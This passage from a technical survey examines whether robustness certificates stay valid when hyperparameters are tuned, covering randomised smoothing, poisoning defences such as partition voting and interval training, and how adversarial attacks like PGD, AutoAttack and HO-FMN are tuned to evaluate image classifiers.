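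*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) extends the result to proportions, such as error rates. If a filter gets 10% of its validation messages wrong and up to 5% of those messages may be false, its error on honest mail could be from 5.3% to 10.5%, even with unlimited data. A provider may therefore be able to choose a good setting from partly corrupted data, but measuring that setting's error precisely requires some data that the spammer cannot reach.

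## Do robustness certificates cover the tuning step?

The certified spam filter's proof was valid even though $\lambda$ was corrupted, because the proof took the finished model as given. Other certificates also treat parts of the learner as fixed, usually including the hyperparameters. If the attacker can influence those parts, the certificate does not describe the real learner.

### Certifying a prediction with random noise

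Against test-time attacks, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call randomised smoothing the dominant way to obtain certificates. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify an input $x$, it makes many copies of $x$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. If that label has probability $p$ under the noise, and $p$ is above one half, no change to $x$ shorter than

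$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the label that $g$ returns. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$ the radius is therefore 0.64. For a small colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, that is as much as changing every value by about 3 of 255 brightness levels.

The proof asks how much a shift could hurt. An attacker who moves $x$ by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that give label A with probability $p$ at $x$, the one that loses the most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The centre of the cloud starts $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations inside A's side, and the shift uses up $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ of them. A's probability after the attack is therefore at least

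$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below $R$. No other classifier can do worse, so the result holds for a network of any size.

The noise level $\sigma$ is a hyperparameter. A larger value allows larger radii but obscures more of the image, which lowers accuracy. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) report in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that engineers usually choose $\sigma$ arbitrarily or by cross-validation and then use it for every input. This kind of tuning does not invalidate the proof, because $\sigma$ is fixed before the attacked input arrives and is the same at $x$ and at $x+\delta$.

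### Choosing the noise separately for each input

The best noise level depends on the input. An input far from any boundary could tolerate more noise and get a larger radius, but one close to a boundary may be mislabeled unless the noise is small. Alfarra and colleagues therefore tune $\sigma$ for each input, using gradient steps to find the value that gives the largest radius.

The standard proof does not cover this classifier, as Alfarra and colleagues point out. The proof assumes the same $\sigma$ at the clean and attacked inputs, but this classifier tunes $\sigma$ separately for each input. A hypothetical one-dimensional example shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose a network gives label B between 0.2 and 0.4 and label A everywhere else. At the clean input 0, with $\sigma=0.5$, about 87% of the noisy copies get label A, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.56. Suppose an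 attacker then moves the input to 0.3, which is within that radius. With the same $\sigma$, A keeps its majority, as the proof guarantees, with 84% of the noisy copies. But if the tuning rule picks $\sigma=0.05$ at 0.3, 95% of the copies get label B and the classifier's output changes.

This failure is easy to understand from the objective that Alfarra and colleagues state, in which tuning keeps whatever label a starting value $\sigma_0$ gives and increases only the radius. The tuned classifier therefore gives every input the same label as a classifier that uses $\sigma_0$ throughout, so its real robustness cannot have improved.

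Their repair adds a memory that stores every input the system has classified, with its label and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, the system gives it the stored label. If the input falls outside that region but its own certified region overlaps the stored one, the system shrinks the new region. These two rules keep certified regions with different labels from overlapping.

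The drawback is that answers depend on the order of the inputs. In the example, if 0 arrives first, the system stores label A for everything within 0.56, so 0.3 also gets A. If 0.3 arrives first, it gets B, and the region around 0 shrinks to a radius of about 0.22. The memory also doesn't protect inputs the system has not yet seen. If an attacker sends only the altered image, and never the original, no stored region covers it. Alfarra and colleagues report that no two regions with different labels overlapped in any of their experiments, so the repair never had to change a radius. This finding is weak reassurance, because ordinary test images lie far apart, while an attacker would deliberately choose a point inside a region.

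### How fast the noise level may vary

Súkeník and colleagues worked out what a valid proof requires when $\sigma$ varies. With two different noise levels, the worst-case classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one, and the attacker can gain from the change in $\sigma$ as well as from the shift in the input.

In high dimensions, changing $\sigma$ alone can change the predicted label. The length of a noise vector with $N$ independent entries is close to $\sigma\sqrt N$ and varies little from one draw to the next. For a colour image with 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about $27.7\pm0.4$ when $\sigma=0.5$ and about $24.9\pm0.3$ when $\sigma=0.45$. A network could in principle answer A whenever the noise is longer than 26.3 and B otherwise. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.45 would then change the label of an unaltered image. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this,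 but a certificate that makes no assumptions about the network must also hold for networks that do.

Let $\sigma_0$ be the noise level at the clean input and $\sigma_1$ a lower level at the attacked one. Súkeník and colleagues prove that certification is impossible if

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}<\sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{N}}}$$

With $p=0.999$ and $N=3{,}072$, the right-hand side is 0.951. A slightly sharper version of the bound gives these limits for three standard image collections:

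| Images | Lowest $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ at $p=0.9$ | Lowest $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ at $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 values) | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (196,608 values) | 0.997 | 0.994 |

A constant $\sigma=0.5$ with $p=0.999$ certifies a radius of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10. If $\sigma$ varies, certifying a radius of even 1 requires $\sigma$ to be at least 0.477 for every image within that distance. These are only necessary conditions, and in practice $\sigma$ must vary still less. The permitted variation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so a sound input-dependent $\sigma$ is almost constant on large images. Súkeník and colleagues built one that satisfies these limits and found that it eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they think the design needs further improvement.

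Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, return to noise tailored to each input and argue that their version is sound without a memory or a limit on variation. A small network uses the image to set a separate noise level for each pixel. In their soundness theorem, the noise settings depend only on the clean input $x$ and stay the same for every altered version $x+\delta$.

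The theorem is correct for a classifier that knows $x$, but a deployed classifier receives only $x+\delta$. If it computes the noise settings from $x+\delta$, the attacker can influence them, and the example on the line applies again. Hong and colleagues write that their method "conceptually ensures robustness" around $x$ without injecting noise into altered inputs. This is a property of the clean input with the noise settings held fixed, so it does not establish how the running system will respond to an attacked image. The paper's other two designs avoid this problem by using the same noise pattern for every input, either fixed or learned for the whole data set, so the ordinary proof applies.

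### Reporting the best of several noise levels

Tuning $\sigma$ also creates a statistical error. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get label A, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897, and the radius for $\sigma=0.5$ falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The certificate is wrong with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.

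Suppose an engineer computes such a radius for 20 values of $\sigma$ and reports the largest. As with validation error, picking the best result favours lucky estimates. The probability that at least one of the 20 limits is wrong can be as high as

$$20\times0.001=2\%$$

The expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images can then reach 200, compared with 10 for a single value chosen in advance.

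This error is easy to correct. The engineer can compute each limit with an error probability of $\alpha/20$, which keeps the total error probability at or below $\alpha$. The largest possible radius, reached when all 100,000 copies agree, then falls by 2%, from about $3.81\sigma$ to $3.72\sigma$. Alternatively, the engineer can choose $\sigma$ with one batch of noisy copies and certify with a fresh batch, which needs no correction. Neither method makes it valid to use a different $\sigma$ for each input. The correction ensures that each of the 20 radii holds for its own classifier, but taking the largest radius at each input still describes a mixture of the 20 classifiers, and nobody deploys that mixture.

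*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) shows how to deploy such a mixture soundly. The system tries the largest $\sigma$ first, returns a label if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise moves on to the next smaller $\sigma$. The certificate covers the whole sequence, including the possibility that an attack makes an earlier stage stop with the wrong answer. Suppose the threshold is one half and, at $\sigma=1$, label A has 45%, B has 30% and C has 25%. The system moves on to $\sigma=0.25$, where A has 99%. That stage alone would give a radius of 0.58. But an attacker might push B above one half at the first stage, which takes a shift of at least $\Phi^{-1}(0.7)\approx0.52$. The certified radius is therefore the smaller number, 0.52.

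In one of Jeong and Shin's comparisons, this method and a retrained noise-removal model together raised accuracy on unaltered images from 30.6% to 72.5%, and the share of images certified at a radius of 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Choosing $\sigma$ for each input can therefore be useful and sound, provided that the proof covers the choice.

### Voting over separate parts of the training data

Certificates against data poisoning have to cover training itself, so their treatment of tuning matters more. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a simple and strong method that divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding or removing one example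 changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

If the winning label has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the prediction cannot change until the attacker has added or removed more than

$$\Big\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

examples, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 250 parts and a vote of 150 to 100, each corrupted model can take a vote from one side and give it to the other, so 25 corrupted models produce a tie at 125. The prediction therefore tolerates 25 poisoned examples if ties favour the winner, and 24 if they do not. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an insertion, since the altered version may land in a different part, so the vote tolerates only 12 alterations.

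The theorem assumes that the number of parts, the hash function and the procedure for training a model on each part are fixed. The procedure must also be deterministic, meaning that the same part always yields the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples in each part before training and fixing the random seeds.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model trains on fewer images. On CIFAR-10, 250 parts leave about 200 images per model. Individual models are right 35% of the time and their vote is right 56% of the time, and the method certifies half of the test images against five insertions or deletions. With 50 parts, the vote is right 70% of the time, and the method certifies half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. Handwritten digits are much easier. With 1,200 parts, the vote is right 96% of the time, and the method certifies half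 of the test images against 448 insertions or deletions.

Later methods share training examples between models in more elaborate ways. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several models according to a fixed scheme. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train models on random subsets and assume the worst about any subset that contains a poisoned example. Their certificates hold only with a stated probability. The method needs limits on both the winner's and the runner-up's share of the vote, so it gives each limit half of the permitted error.

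There may be little room for a scheme fundamentally better than voting over parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if a task needs $n$ clean examples to learn, no learner with $N$ examples can withstand more than some multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If that is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the limit, as long as the individual models use the most data-efficient training procedure. Good tuning can make training more data-efficient, which is a reason to tune the individual models.

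### Tuning inside each part, or once for all of them

If each of the 250 models tunes its hyperparameters using only the examples in its own part for both training and validation, then training and tuning together are still a deterministic function of that part. A poisoned example may change the part's validation score, chosen penalty and model, but it can change only one vote. The theorem therefore still applies, and the 150-to-100 vote still tolerates about 25 poisoned examples.

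Now suppose the engineer tunes the penalty once, on all the data, and uses the result for all 250 models. A single poisoned example can then affect every vote. Suppose a weak penalty gives 412 validation errors and a strong one gives 413, so the engineer chooses the weak one. On some message, the models vote 150 to 100 for "spam" under the weak penalty but 140 to 110 for "legitimate" under the strong one. An attacker can reverse the choice of penalty by inserting two validation examples whose labels match the predictions under the strong penalty but not under the weak one. The prediction changes after 2 insertions, although the formula gives 25.

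Levine and Feizi found a leak of this kind in code they had adopted from another group. Before training, the code rescaled the images using constants computed from the entire training set, even when the model trained on only a small subset. They fixed it by computing the constants separately for each subset. They called the error minor, and it probably had little effect on accuracy, but it would have invalidated the proof, because any poisoned image could change the constants for all the models.

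A trusted validation set does not by itself make shared tuning safe. If the candidate models train on untrusted data, their validation errors depend on the poison, and so does the choice among the candidates. One fix is to train and validate the candidates on only trusted data. Another is to let each part train its own candidates and compare them on a shared trusted set. The attacker can't change that set, so it is a constant in the proof.

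The second option also avoids tuning on very small validation sets. Setting aside 40 of a part's 200 images for validation gives a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points in a model's measured accuracy, too large to distinguish most settings. With the 20 images per part in Levine and Feizi's largest experiment, tuning inside a part is hardly possible. A shared trusted set of several hundred images would give a much clearer comparison. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Training all 250 CIFAR-10 models took roughly 2.4 hours on one graphics processor, so trying 20 settings in every part would take about two days.

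Levine and Feizi's version for label-flipping attacks uses shared data in this way. The attacker can change labels but not images, so every model can learn visual features from all the images and then use only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, accuracy rises to 90%, and the predictions for half of the test images can withstand 124 flipped labels.

The number of parts, $k$, cannot be tuned within a part, because the parts depend on $k$. If an engineer picks $k$ by comparing accuracies on untrusted data, the whole vote depends on the poison. The engineer has to choose $k$ using trusted data or fix it before the data arrive.

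### Bounds carried through gradient training

Voting requires an unusual learner made up of hundreds of models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies an ordinary network trained by gradient steps. The method replaces each weight with an interval that contains every value the weight could have under any permitted attack. At each step, it bounds the gradient of every example over all the weights in the current intervals, assumes the worst about the examples that could be poisoned, and widens the intervals accordingly. If all the weights in the final intervals give the same prediction, no permitted attack can change it.

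The courier firm from earlier can illustrate the method. Suppose it has ten records averaging 10 minutes, and an attacker can change one of them by up to 5 minutes at each step. The average $m$ then lies between 9.5 and 10.5. The firm starts with an estimate of $w=0$ and updates it by

$$w\leftarrow w-0.5\,(w-m)$$

After one step, $w$ lies between 4.75 and 5.25. For the second step, the method bounds the gradient $w-m$ between $-5.75$ and $-4.25$. It then combines the lowest weight with the largest gradient and the highest weight with the smallest, which gives an interval from 6.875 to 8.125. But $w$ can only reach values from 7.125 to 7.875. The computed interval is too wide because the method pairs a low weight with a gradient that only a high weight could produce.

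The excess grows quickly. After ten steps, the interval is 57 minutes wide, although the attacker can move the estimate only within a 1-minute range. Neural networks have the same problem, and their bounds are looser still because the method assumes the worst for every weight at once. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to get a useful certificate. They also found that the bounds loosened faster with a higher learning rate or a wider or deeper network.

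The certificate holds constant the network's architecture, initial weights, learning rate, batch size, data order and number of training steps. It doesn't cover early stopping on data that the attacker can influence, because the poison may then change the number of steps. The poison limit is unusual because it applies to each batch rather than to the whole data set.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, interval training certified less than Levine and Feizi's vote at every attack size. But the vote used 3,000 models, while interval training typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training of one model. Sosnin and colleagues adapted a classifier of retinal scans to a new disease, using batches with 3,000 scans of that disease. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the classifier's accuracy before the adaptation.

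### Attackers who adapt while the model learns

All these poisoning certificates assume the attacker changes a data set before training starts. If a model learns continually from its users, an attacker can watch its progress and adjust the poison. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies learners against this stronger attacker. At each step the learner receives one example, which is poisoned with a fixed probability, and updates its parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The attacker sees the entire history before choosing each poisoned example $z$.

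The certificate bounds the attacker's average gain $\ell(\theta)$ over a long run. For any function $\psi$ of the parameters, the average gain is at most

$$\max_{\theta,z}\;\Big(\mathbb E\big[\psi(\theta')\big]+\ell(\theta)-\psi(\theta)\Big)$$

Over a long run, the $\psi$ terms cancel from one step to the next, which leaves the average of $\ell$. The evaluator can choose the $\psi$ that gives the lowest bound.

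Suppose the courier firm updates its estimate after every delivery by $\theta'=\theta+\eta(z-\theta)$. Honest deliveries average 10 minutes. An attacker, who can report at most 60 minutes, submits 5% of the reports and wants to inflate the estimate, so $\ell=\theta-10$. With $\psi=\theta/\eta$, the expression in brackets simplifies to $0.05z-0.5$, which is at most 2.5. No attacker can therefore inflate the estimate by more than 2.5 minutes on average, even by adapting the reports to earlier estimates. An attacker who always reports 60 minutes reaches this bound exactly.

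The update rule must stay the same throughout the run, including the learning rate $\eta$ and any penalty. If the firm retuned $\eta$ as reports came in, the $\psi$ terms in this proof would no longer cancel. Bose and colleagues instead choose the hyperparameters $\phi$ before the run, by minimising

$$\mathbb E\big[\,b(\phi)+\kappa\,c(\phi)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the expected loss without an attack, $c$ is the certified bound under attack, and $\kappa$ sets their relative importance. The average runs over simulated data distributions, because the learner does not know the real one in advance. The learner commits to its hyperparameters before the attack, using a proven bound instead of the worst attack that a search happened to find. This choice is only as good as the simulations, which the attacker must not have influenced.

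In principle, the certificate could cover a learner that retunes $\eta$ during the run if the proof treated $\eta$ as part of the changing state along with $\theta$, because the general bound permits any update rule. But the maximisation would be harder, and Bose and colleagues can compute it efficiently only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

### Certifying every setting the learner might choose

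To bound the pipeline worst case, a certificate has to allow for the tuning rule choosing a different setting after each attack. One solution is to prove that the choice does not affect the prediction. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) does this for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among its $K$ closest training examples. Cross-validation chooses $K$, so a poisoned example too far from the input to be one of those neighbours can still change the prediction by changing $K$, for instance from 3 to 5.

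Li and colleagues assume that up to $n$ of the training examples are poisoned, without knowing which. A prediction is robust if removing any $n$ or fewer examples, and then choosing $K$ again, leaves it unchanged. Checking every case is impractical, since even with $n=2$ there are 1.8 billion ways to remove two examples from a training set of 60,000.

For each candidate $K$, their quick check takes the $K+n$ closest examples, since removing $n$ examples can bring in at most $n$ new neighbours, and removes $n$ that carry the winning label. If that label still wins, and is the same for every candidate $K$, the prediction is safe whichever $K$ cross-validation would choose. Suppose $n=2$, the candidates are 1, 3 and 5, and the seven closest messages are six spam followed by one legitimate. After the removals, spam wins by 1 to 0, 3 to 0 and 4 to 1, so the prediction is certified without running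 cross-validation.

If the quick check fails, a slower search looks for a removal that changes the prediction. It skips removals that leave too many of the input's neighbours in place, and reruns cross-validation on the others, recomputing only the errors that the removal could have affected. The results, as percentages of test inputs, were:

| Data set | Poison limit | Proved robust | Proved not robust |
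|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 3 | 86.6 | 6.7 |
| Digits | 16 | 80.0 | 19.0 |
| HAR (phone motion sensors) | 97 | 71.8 | 26.8 |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6 | 94.4 |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0 | 64.0 |

Few inputs remained undecided, so the low figure for letters reflects a fragile learner rather than a loose certificate. On MNIST, the quick check alone accounted for all the certified predictions. This is a strong result because all the candidates, which ranged from 1 to a tenth of the training set's size, had to agree.

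The quick check is stricter than necessary because it includes settings that the tuning rule would not choose under any permitted attack. For other learners, an evaluator could first rule those out. Suppose interval training bounds the trusted-validation error under any permitted attack between 4% and 9% for setting 1, 6% and 12% for setting 2, and 11% and 15% for setting 3. The tuning rule would never choose setting 3, since its lowest possible error is above setting 1's highest, so only settings 1 and 2 need to agree on a prediction. This would extend the method of Sosnin and colleagues to a tuned learner, although their intervals are loose and might leave most settings to check.

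### Putting the choice inside the proof

A certificate can also cover the tuning rule by treating it as part of the learner. Li and colleagues' slower search does this by rerunning cross-validation for each possible set of clean data. On the Iris data with $n=2$, it gave the same result as full enumeration for all 15 test flowers and took 5 seconds per flower instead of 3,086. The approach depends on nearest-neighbour classifiers needing no training beyond the choice of $K$. A neural network would have to be retrained for every candidate set.

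Voting over parts scales better because its proof makes no assumptions about what happens inside a part, so the tuning rule there can be arbitrarily complicated. Jeong and Shin's sequence of noise levels is the counterpart for test-time attacks. Both methods limit how far the attacker's influence over the choice of setting can spread, and neither requires predicting which setting the learner will choose.

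### Tuning with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect a learner's output. It was designed to protect the people in a data set, but Chen and colleagues also list it among the few certified defences against general poisoning. A randomised learner $M$ has this property with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one added or removed example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

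$$P\big(M(D')\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D)\in S\big)$$

Learners usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise during training. If an attacker adds $k$ examples, the privacy inequality applies $k$ times, so the expected error can grow by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a clean error of 5%, ten poisoned examples can raise the expected error to at most 13.6%. With 23 examples, the bound is about 50%.

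Tuning weakens the guarantee because a learner that trains several models and keeps the best uses the data several times. If it trains 20 models and compares them on a trusted validation set, then under the simplest analysis the parameters add up to $20\varepsilon$. The tuned learner's bound is then below 50% only when a single example is poisoned.

Making the number of trials random reduces this cost. In each trial, the learner draws a setting at random, trains a model privately and scores it on the trusted set. After each trial it stops with probability $\gamma$, and at the end it returns the model with the best score. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a single trial produces the model $y$, and $G(y)$ the probability that it produces one with a better score. Adding up the possible numbers of trials, and ignoring ties, gives the probability that the learner returns $y$:

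$$\frac{\gamma\,p(y)}{\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,G(y)\big)^2}$$

Changing one example can multiply $p(y)$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and reduce $G(y)$ by at most the same factor. Because the denominator is squared, the expression grows by a factor of at most $e^{3\varepsilon}$. Tuning therefore triples the $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee, regardless of the number of settings or the expected number of trials.

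This guarantee covers the entire tuned learner, including the choice of setting, but it is weak. In the example, the bound stays below 50% for up to 7 poisoned examples, down from 23. Getting back to 23 would require $\varepsilon=0.033$ for each trial, and the extra noise would raise the clean error from which the bound starts. If the attacker can also change the validation data, the scores need noise too. Bose and colleagues describe differential privacy's protection against poisoning as limited to some settings, even before tuning weakens it. The advantage of differential privacy over voting is that it produces one model trained on all the data.

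## How should attacks be chosen and tuned against a finished model?

Most large networks have no tight robustness certificate, so evaluators attack the finished model and count its failures. The learner's hyperparameters and weights are fixed by then, so the measured worst case depends only on the attacker. Attacks also have hyperparameters, and poor settings make the model look more robust than it is.

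### How a default setting fails

Most strong attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at or near the original image $x$ and repeats the step

$$x_{i+1}=\Pi\big(x_i+\eta\,g_i\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest image within the permitted distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The evaluator has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the loss.

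A bad choice of loss can make the attack useless. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the network gives label $j$ the score $z_j$ and the probability $p_j$, and $y$ is the true label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla z_j$$

If the true label's score is 110 higher than any other, the other labels have probabilities of about $10^{-48}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so the attack doesn't change the input, whatever the step size. Dividing all the scores by ten would cut the lead to 11 and restore the gradient without changing any prediction.

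Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published defence that classified 81.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack, which suggests near-perfect robustness. Two attacks that did not use cross-entropy each reduced its accuracy to about 41%.

### Broken defences, 2018 to 2020

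The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 disabled the gradient in one of three ways, and each required a redesigned attack. Some defences contained an operation with no useful derivative, so the attack ran that operation as normal but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others added randomness, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The rest passed the input through a long loop of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded, so the attack avoided the loop by searching over different variables.

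A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into guidelines. They warned against running even the best existing attacks with default hyperparameters, because researchers had tuned those defaults on earlier defences. Different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. The group called for adaptive attacks, which evaluators design or tune against the defence under test, and asked evaluators to report all hyperparameters and how they chose them.

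Most researchers took up adaptive attacks, but many applied them badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got around all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences, although almost all had been evaluated with adaptive attacks. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known tools.

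Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found attacks that used a loss that does not track success. Suppose one permitted change to an image leaves the true label with a probability of 40% and two wrong labels with 30% each. Another change leaves the true label with 45% and a single wrong label with 55%. An attack that minimises the true label's probability selects the first change, even though only the second causes an error. A better optimiser would only find the first change more reliably. For reasons like this, they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

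### One attack for the whole test set, or the best attack for each input

An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine the results. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still labels input $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if the attack succeeds. With $n$ test inputs, the evaluator can report accuracy under the best single attack,

$$\min_a\;\frac1n\sum_x c_a(x)$$

or let the attack differ from one input to the next:

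$$\frac1n\sum_x\;\min_a\,c_a(x)$$

Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly, one attack breaks 30 of them, and another attack breaks a different 30. The best single attack leaves 70 correct, so the first formula gives a robustness of 70%. Together the attacks break 60 images, so the second formula gives 40%. If both attacks had broken the same 30 images, both formulas would give 70%. The second formula, which is computed per example, never gives a higher figure than the first. It also matches the definition of the worst case for a finished model, which takes the maximum separately for each input.

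Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example figure partly because it avoids inconclusive comparisons, in which one defence does better against one attack and a second defence does better against another. Using this figure means assuming that the attacker can try every attack and keep whichever works, as a white-box attacker can.

Counting an attack as successful after a single run can make a randomised model look less robust than it is. If the model makes a mistake 10% of the time on every input, whatever the attacker does, and an evaluator runs 20 attacks once each, at least one will appear to succeed on about 88% of inputs. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein therefore ran each attack five times and, for each input, kept the attack with the best average result.

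The per-example figure is often close to that of the best single attack. In the main results of Croce and Hein, which cover 46 deterministic models, it was more than one percentage point lower for only five. The largest gap was between 29.1% and 26.9%. Running several attacks helps more by limiting the error in the robustness estimate when one of them fails badly.

### AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model

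Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset hyperparameters and combines them by the per-example rule. The last column of the table shows how far each attack fell short of the best of the four on the model where it did worst.

| Attack | How it searches | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps of automatic size | 89 points |
| APGD with a ratio loss | The same, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | 12 points |
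| FAB | Gradient steps towards the smallest harmful change | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random changes, without gradients | 70 points |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size so that early steps explore widely and later ones refine the best result. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

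The ratio loss solves the problem of very large scores. For an image that the model still labels correctly, its basic form is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_y-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second and third highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot hide its weaknesses by inflating them.

AutoAttack gave lower robustness estimates than the original evaluations for 48 of 49 published deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's estimate was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluators, who had restarted a 200-step attack 180 times.

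AutoAttack is "parameter-free" for its user, but its designers chose settings that may not suit a new defence. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. Most of the models on which it lost had masked gradients, and constant steps of $2\epsilon$ worked best on these. A preset rule is thus least reliable against unusual defences. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

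### HO-FMN tunes the attack for each model

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) instead tunes an existing attack separately for each model. This attack, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. It takes gradient steps towards an error, shrinking the permitted distance from the original image when the current image fools the model and enlarging it when it does not. One run gives a distance for every test image, from which the evaluator can compute the model's accuracy for any limit $\epsilon$.

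The original FMN has a standard loss, optimiser and rule for shrinking the step size. HO-FMN tries three losses and four combinations of optimiser and step-size rule, which makes 12 configurations. For each, it tunes hyperparameters such as the initial step size and the momentum by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. Each configuration gets 32 trials, the first eight of them spread evenly over the search range. The search minimises the median distance at which images fool the attacked model.

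Mura and colleagues tuned the FMN attack on one set of images and tested it on another 1,000, using nine CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, all with published defences. The default FMN overstated the robustness of all 12 models, because the configuration that came first in tuning lowered their measured accuracy by a further 1.9 to 3.9 points.

HO-FMN's advantage over APGD is less clear. The HO-FMN paper reports that the attack found a lower accuracy than both the cross-entropy and ratio versions of APGD on 10 of the 12 models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. For the CIFAR-10 models, this count uses whichever of three HO-FMN configurations did best on the test images. With only the configuration that came first in tuning, HO-FMN finds a lower accuracy than APGD on seven models, the same accuracy on one and a higher accuracy on four. The paper does not compare HO-FMN with the whole of AutoAttack,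 arguing that one attack against four would be an unequal contest.

Some of the losses may arise because the attacks were tuned for median distance, while accuracy was measured at a fixed limit. On the first CIFAR-10 model, the median distance was about 0.048 and the limit was 8/255, or 0.031. The configuration with the smallest median left an accuracy of 72.4% at that limit, while the one ranked third left 71.7%. An evaluator who cares about a particular limit should tune for the error at that limit.

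The best settings differed greatly between models. The initial step size of the top configuration varied from 0.031 to 10, the full search range. When the best setting lies at either end of the range, a wider search might find a stronger attack.

In Mura and colleagues' timing test, tuning one configuration on a batch of 128 images took 263 seconds, so tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes, which is short compared with training a network. But HO-FMN tunes only the components it has, so it cannot attack a detector that its loss leaves out, whatever their settings. Mura and colleagues mention a 2021 method, Adaptive AutoAttack, that also searches over combinations of attack components but does not tune their hyperparameters.

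### When the attacker is also a trained network

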